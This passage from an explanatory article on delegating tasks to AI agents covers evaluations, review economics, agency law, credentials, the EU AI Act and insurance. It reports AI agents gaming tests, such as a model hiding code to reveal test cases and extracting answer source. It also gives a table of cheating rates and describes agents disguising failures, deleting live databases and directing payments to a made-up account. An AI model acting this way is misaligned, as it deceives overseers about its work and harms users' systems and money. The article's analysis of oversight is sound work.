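All of these calculations treat a passed test as evidence that the agent did the work. But an agent can also pass by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibits. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

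The model's time horizon was hard to estimate because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the runs in which it cheated. The cheating also shows that ability doesn't guarantee good conduct. Finding a hidden answer can take considerable skill, so a more capable agent may be better at passing a check without doing the work. In the billing repair, an agent could make the test payment succeed by changing the test, and retrying after each failed check would give it more chances to find such a shortcut.

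Gray Swan, an AI security startup, began publishing cheating rates in early December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate is the share of runs, across 25 scenarios, in which an agent cheated on its task. The last column below shows how many runs it would take for at least one instance of cheating to become more likely than not, if each run were independent:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs until cheating is more likely than not |
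|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1 |

Google's two models had cheating rates of 8.0 and 62.8 per cent, so the company's name is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent might cheat much less often in ordinary work if it had fewer opportunities. They also don't measure harm, such as deleting someone's data, so an agent could have a low rate and still be careless with a live system.

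Whether an agent reports its failures can matter more than its success rate to someone deciding whether to delegate. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 jobs and reports the 10 failures, while another completes 95 and disguises the other 5. If it costs $50 to redo a reported failure and $2,000 to repair a hidden one found weeks later, the first agent's failures cost $500 and the second's cost $10,000. The second agent would still have the longer time horizon, unless the evaluator caught the disguised failures.

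### What the tests leave out

A time horizon counts all failures equally, so an agent that stops and admits it can't continue gets the same score as one that wipes a database. Neither outcome affects anyone in METR's tests, because no customers or colleagues use the systems the agent works on. Agents have done their worst damage on systems that other people were using, as in the incidents at PocketOS and during Anthropic's live-website tests.

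The tasks also have clear goals. METR writes them so that a newcomer can finish them without asking questions, whereas an instruction such as "keep billing working over the weekend" leaves the agent to decide what counts as working. METR has begun to test work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish when success is hard to verify.

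Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Long trials in real settings fill some of the gaps in these tests. In Project Vend, a 2025 trial by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, and the agent made several mistakes. It let customers talk it into discounts, sold some items below cost, and for a time told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

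The agent made these mistakes on short, technically simple tasks. Looking up an item's cost before setting its price takes a person a minute or two. But the agent had to make many such decisions in a row, with customers who had reasons to push for a bargain. A horizon measured on single, self-contained tasks doesn't capture that pressure. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who may have enjoyed testing the agent more than ordinary shoppers would.

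The model is now well over a year old, so the losses are poor evidence of how a current agent would do. Anthropic's second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models and did better financially. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedure, especially requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

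## Theory and law on when a goal can be handed over

An owner can sensibly stop checking each of an agent's actions before the agent is flawless. Checking takes someone's time, so it makes sense only when the damage it prevents outweighs the time spent.

### What one review is worth

A review is worth paying for when it costs less than the chance of harm (p), times the extra share of harmful actions it catches beyond what other checks would have caught (d), times the loss (L):

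p × d × L.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $50,000. If an engineer earns $100 an hour, a ten-second check of a permission prompt costs about $0.28. An engineer who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, prevents $0.68 of losses per check on average, which is more than the check costs. If an automated reviewer has already reviewed the action, the engineer's check raises the share caught by only 0.57 percentage points. It then prevents about $0.03 of losses, and would be worth its cost only if a harmful action cost more than about $490,000.

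These inputs are invented, except for the catch rates, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The last row of the table adds a different kind of review, in which the engineer spends five minutes on one risky step, such as re-running failed charges. It assumes that the engineer catches a little under half of the harmful requests that the automated reviewer misses, but nobody has measured that rate.

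| Review | Chance of harm | Extra share caught | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second look, no other reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6 points | $0.68 | $0.28 |
| Ten-second look after automated review | 1 in 10,000 | 0.57 points | $0.03 | $0.28 |
| Five-minute check of a risky step after automated review | 1 in 100 | 5 points | $25 | $8.33 |

The formula leaves out several drawbacks of review, including the agent's waiting time and the harmless actions a reviewer refuses by mistake. It also treats each review as separate, but people seem to pay less attention as prompts pile up, so a useless review can make the useful ones less careful. Finally, it uses the average loss, but a small company might pay far more than that to avoid a loss that would bankrupt it.

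The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. Suppose customers bear $45,000 of the $50,000. A company that counts only its own $5,000 would value the engineer's unaided look at about $0.07 and drop it, even though the look is worth $0.68 when everyone's losses are counted. Shared infrastructure makes this more likely, because the person who decides how closely to supervise an agent may not be the one harmed when it fails, as happened with PocketOS's customers.

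### What employers already know about delegation

An owner who hires a manager has a similar problem. The owner can't watch every decision, and the manager may want different things. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, who delegates the work, bears the losses that arise when the agent's goals differ from the principal's, as well as the cost of the monitoring needed to narrow that gap. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory to AI, together with the common law of agency, the rules that courts have developed for people who act on someone else's behalf. The article uses agency law as a guide and does not address whether courts should apply it directly to software.

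One of its examples is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves out which customers the agent may target and what kinds of marketing are acceptable. Human agents also get vague instructions, and the law fills some of the gaps. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the US rules, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes has to ask. The agent also owes a duty of loyalty, so the principal doesn't have to list every forbidden act. A bookkeeper told to keep billing working over the weekend would know not to charge anyone twice. An engineer who gives an AI agent the same instruction can't rely on these duties. The automated reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested also did badly when nobody had stated the rule.

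By law, a human agent may generally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to consent, or in an emergency when the two can't communicate. Coding agents routinely hand work to subagents, and the user may not know how many are running.

Employers usually encourage good work with rewards and penalties, but Kolt doubts these would work on AI agents. An agent has no use for a bonus, and programming it to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt adds that the problem with AI agents is often competence, whereas with people it is usually motivation. That distinction now looks less clear, since GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests took considerable competence.

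Monitoring has limits too. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. Kolt quotes the warning and adds that some work can't be judged at the time it is done. A client may be unable to tell whether an investment adviser's decision is sound, because the information needed to judge it doesn't exist yet. A second AI model can handle the speed and scale of monitoring, but it can fail in the same ways as the agent. Kolt also points out that monitoring detects problems but doesn't prevent them. The reviewers in Codex and Claude Code avoid this last limit because they can block an action before it runs.

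In other respects, AI agents are easier to supervise than employees. They can keep a detailed record of everything they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. For example, before giving an agent access to the live billing service, a company could recreate last night's failure 300 times on an isolated copy and count how often the agent charges the wrong customer.

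### Splitting a goal into work that someone can verify

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a procedure for delegating work to AI agents but reports no trials of it.

The delegator first assesses how serious a failure would be, how hard the result is to verify and whether it could be undone, along with the task's cost, duration and uncertainty. Under "contract-first decomposition", the delegator then assigns a task only once there is a precise way to verify its outcome. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts until each part matches an available check, and reserves some parts for people. The check can be a set of software tests, an outside auditor or a panel of experts.

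The delegator then writes a specification covering the agent's role, its resource limits, how often it must report and what evidence of ability it needs. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work it receives access only when needed and only until the task ends, sometimes after a person approves. An agent that passes part of the job to a helper can pass on only the permissions that part requires. Permissions can also be limited to specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. The system cancels permissions automatically if it detects suspicious behaviour.

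If a reversible task fails, the system can reassign it by itself, but if an irreversible, critical task fails, the system must stop the work or bring in a person. Once the work passes its check, the delegator accepts it and releases payment. For work that is hard to judge, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the agent's side post a deposit, which it can lose if the delegator successfully challenges the result within an agreed period.

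The paper exempts short, low-risk tasks from most of this procedure because following it would take more effort than the task is worth. By the same reasoning, a ten-second look at every command achieves too little for the effort it takes.

### Identity and reversal

A well-designed assignment doesn't help outsiders who encounter the agent. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as trained drivers. They propose shared systems outside the agent that attribute its actions to someone, shape its dealings with others and help repair damage.

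Attribution starts with identity binding, which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only to someone with a good reason to ask. Each running copy of an agent could also carry an ID that links it to any helpers it creates. If Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip had carried an ID, the Philadelphia police could have seen at once that it came from an Anthropic test. IDs might also have given the volunteers who run DN42 an alternative to banning all agents.

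*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a credential that combines identity with limited authority. The owner issues it to one agent, and it specifies a permission with a start and end time. The owner can revoke the permission early if the agent misbehaves. Ownership is recorded separately, so a person remains responsible for the agent after the permission expires.

Chan and colleagues propose repairing damage with rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. Banks already do this for fraudulent payments. But a rollback can't undo a physical injury, and users may watch an agent less carefully if they expect someone else to undo its mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest charging for the protection, through an insurance premium or a deductible.

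Some of these tools are useful straight away, while others depend on wide adoption. A company can set up rollbacks for its own systems, but an agent ID does little unless the websites the agent visits recognise it. Safety certificates for agents could mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy certifier TRUSTe, which often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

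### A billing agent with limited authority

These ideas fit the billing repair fairly well, because most of its steps are easy to separate. An engineer who wants to leave an agent in charge from Friday evening until Monday morning could issue a credential that expires at six on Monday and divide the work like this:

| Step | What the agent may do | How to verify it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
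| Diagnose the fault | Read logs and settings | Compare the diagnosis with the logs | Nothing to undo |
| Correct the memory setting | Edit one file | Automated tests | Restore the earlier version |
| Restart the service | One restart an hour, outside busy periods | A test payment and the error rate | Return to the previous release; interrupted customers must try again |
| Re-run failed charges | Draft a list; charge at most 20 customers, up to $50 each | Compare the list with failed and later payments | Refund the customer |
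| Delete customer data | Nothing | Not applicable | Restore from a tested backup |

The limit on charges works without supervision, so even if the agent charges all 20 customers wrongly, it takes no more than $1,000. If the chance of a loss that size is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $0.10, and a ten-second review would cost more than it saved even if the engineer caught every mistake. Limiting the agent's credential can therefore justify less supervision even if the agent is no more reliable.

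The arrangement depends on software that can enforce such narrow permissions, and Railway's tokens apparently could not do this for PocketOS. If the payment provider offers only full access or none, the engineer has to build a small program between the agent and the provider to enforce the limit of 20.

The plan also covers only the steps that the engineer thought of. If the fault is an expired contract with the payment provider, the agent has no permission to renew it and has to wake somebody up. That is safer than letting the agent look for a way around the restriction, but the engineer has delegated only a list of permitted actions, not the whole goal of keeping billing working.

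### When nobody can check the result for months

Some goals can't be divided so neatly. Suppose the company asks an agent to reduce the number of customers who leave after a failed payment. The agent decides when to retry a card, what to write to the customer and when to suspend the account. The company will need about six months to learn whether more customers stay.

Splitting the task helps only a little. Software can check that each email contains the right amount and each discount is within the limit, but every part can pass while the overall policy drives customers away, perhaps because the agent emails them too often. The agent could improve a faster measure, such as the number of failed payments each week, by closing the accounts of people whose cards often fail. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this pattern, in which a system given an incomplete objective pushes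 whatever its designers left out to an extreme.

Adding a supervisor doesn't solve the problem either. An experienced manager who approves every email would still be guessing how customers will behave in six months, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Data & Society's fruit fly case was easier because an expert who read the agent's steps could find the error straight away.

The company can still limit how much it stands to lose before the evidence arrives. If the agent makes r decisions a day, a share q of them are wrong, each wrong decision costs ℓ, and errors take T days to show up, the loss by then is

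r × q × ℓ × T.

If an agent made 200 decisions a day, one in a hundred was wrong, and each error cost $40, the company would lose $14,400 over a delay of 180 days. If the agent handled only 5 per cent of customers at first, the loss would be $720, and the other 95 per cent would serve as a comparison group. If the agent handled every customer but an expert read a sample of decisions every week and recognised the bad pattern within seven days, the loss would be $560. The comparison group is more dependable than the weekly review, because an expert may not recognise a bad policy from reading individual decisions.

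Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people may discover errors long after accepting the work. They propose lowering the agent's reputation score retroactively, even after the period for disputes has closed. This gives whoever runs the agent a reason to fix old mistakes, but it is a slow way to learn which agents to trust. A company that discovers an error after six months may have already switched to a newer model, and the lowered score would apply to an agent it no longer uses.

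A small trial also reveals little about rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 would cause a major scandal, an agent that makes ten decisions a day would probably run for six months without causing one. For such goals, the company needs a firm limit on the worst outcome, such as forbidding the agent to close any account. If it can't set one, it has little basis for delegating the goal, whether or not a person supervises the agent.

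### Whether any agent should have full autonomy

Some researchers would object to giving agents much more autonomy even if limits and trials worked well. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They worry most about safety and prefer systems that leave people some control.

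Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. The weekend billing agent would not qualify, because it can't exceed the access its credential gives it, however long it runs. So their argument supports firm limits on access at least as strongly as it supports having a person watch. It also doesn't settle how to weigh the risks against the benefits. Greater risk is a reason for caution at every level of autonomy, but it doesn't by itself show how much autonomy to allow.

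A fully autonomous agent would have to make moral decisions, and Tomašev and colleagues consider current agents so poor at this that people may never choose to allow full autonomy. They also worry that if agents do all the routine work, the engineer who steps in during an emergency will have had little recent practice. They suggest sometimes giving people tasks that an agent could have done, so that people remain able to judge the agent's work. For the billing service, an engineer might do one repair in ten by hand. That would be slower, but the engineer would be better prepared for a fault that the agent can't fix.

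Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so people could stay involved however capable the models become. A bank could keep a person in charge of loan refusals because applicants want someone to appeal to, even if the agent made fewer mistakes. The reason for involving a person may therefore have nothing to do with catching errors, and evidence that people catch few errors would not refute such a reason.

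Supporters of wider delegation point to the cost of waiting. Suppose the billing failure loses the company $2,000 an hour and nobody can respond for three hours on a Saturday night, so waiting costs $6,000. If a bad repair would cost $50,000, the company does better by letting the agent act if the chance of a bad repair is below 12 per cent. The answer changes if the agent might do something far worse, so the case for delegation is strongest when the agent's credentials already limit the damage it can do.

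They can also argue that human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Kolt warns that relying heavily on it is impractical and defeats the purpose of using an agent. Chan and colleagues expect that AI systems could eventually spot problematic behaviour better than people can, and their proposed "oversight layer" lets a trusted automated system take the user's place. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, agents would earn freedom gradually, starting with compulsory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, and working with little interference once they had good records. But an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues note. A company should therefore count only successes on work like the job it wants done, since 1,000 correct restarts are poor evidence that an agent can handle refunds.

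The two sides are closer on the billing repair than their general positions suggest, since both could accept an agent that restarts a service alone under a narrow, temporary permission. They disagree about goals that nobody can reduce to such permissions. For those, a critic of autonomy would keep a person in charge, while a supporter would run a trial and extend the agent's authority if it went well.

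### Who answers for an agent's actions

An AI agent is not a legal entity, so someone harmed by one has to seek compensation from a person or a company. There may be several candidates, which lawyers call the problem of many hands. At PocketOS, one company trained the model, another built the coding tool, a third hosted the database and a fourth gave the agent its task.

Traditional agency law could make matters worse if courts applied it mechanically. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends partly on how much control the principal has, so a company that left its AI agent unsupervised would be in a better legal position than one that watched it. Matthew Oliver, a scholar quoted by Kolt, warns that people who run AI programs could then escape liability by choosing not to control them.

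Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the PocketOS case, Crane could have used a narrower token, and Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it later did. The test doesn't settle how to divide the blame between them. The question of resources also matters when an individual runs an agent at home. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that by March 2026 OpenClaw had more than 260,000 stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like. A hobbyist whose agent harms a business may be unable to pay for the damage.

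A more useful rule in agency law concerns negligence. Under the Restatement, a principal can be liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt proposes a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would make it risky to give an agent an access token with broad permissions and leave it unsupervised, but it would not require anyone to approve every action. The Restatement limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. After the widely reported database deletions of 2025 and 2026, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another.

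When agents delegate to other agents, it can become unclear who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. Software can't pay damages, so a company would have to take on any liability the agent accepts. Tomašev and colleagues also share Data & Society's concern about people being blamed for failures they had no real chance of stopping.

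### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

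Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a high-risk AI agent could work through a long task if a person was able to follow it and intervene. The rule is stricter for certain systems that identify people from physical features, where two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article says that "natural persons" must be able to oversee high-risk systems, so an automated reviewer would not be enough by itself.

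The people in charge must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this duty would be difficult to enforce and that the law focuses on providers and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that awareness may not make people more careful.

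None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, also gives December 2027 for the listed areas.

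These categories depend on what a system is for, so they would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not one that repairs an ordinary company's billing service. A coding agent that can delete thousands of customers' records may therefore face no oversight requirement under Article 14, although it could do more damage than some of the systems the article covers.

### Standards and insurance

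The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on technical standards for agents in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) lists identity, security and the ability of different systems to work together among the initiative's concerns. The law firm Pillsbury describes a separate NIST concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and planned sessions to hear from finance, health care and education. This work addresses many of the same problems as the proposals for agent IDs and limited credentials. If it leads to common standards, a website could recognise an agent's credential without a special arrangement with each AI company.

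Insurers have moved faster. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, the cover most businesses carry against claims by outsiders. Carrier Management (2026) reports that one exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury connected with generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions, and in July a lawyer told the magazine that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them.

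Some insurers write their own definitions of AI. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026* says these definitions increasingly name autonomous agents along with language models and image generators. One presenter quoted in the article thought the wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a part. The article predicts lawsuits over the definitions.

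General liability insurance might not have covered a deleted database anyway. According to the law firm Fenwick, companies have traditionally relied on cyber policies for data breaches involving AI and on technology-errors policies for liability from faulty software. These policies usually didn't mention AI, so it was unclear what they covered. Insurers are now adding explicit terms, more often to exclude AI losses than to include them. A company should check all three policies before leaving an agent alone with customers' data.

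An insurance exclusion can give the company more reason to review. If an insurer covers $45,000 of a $50,000 loss, the company has reason to count only the remaining $5,000 when deciding whether a review is worthwhile. Without that cover, it has to count the full $50,000, provided the law makes it pay for harm to others. But if the company can't afford the loss, the exclusion leaves its customers worse off, because they may have nobody to collect from.
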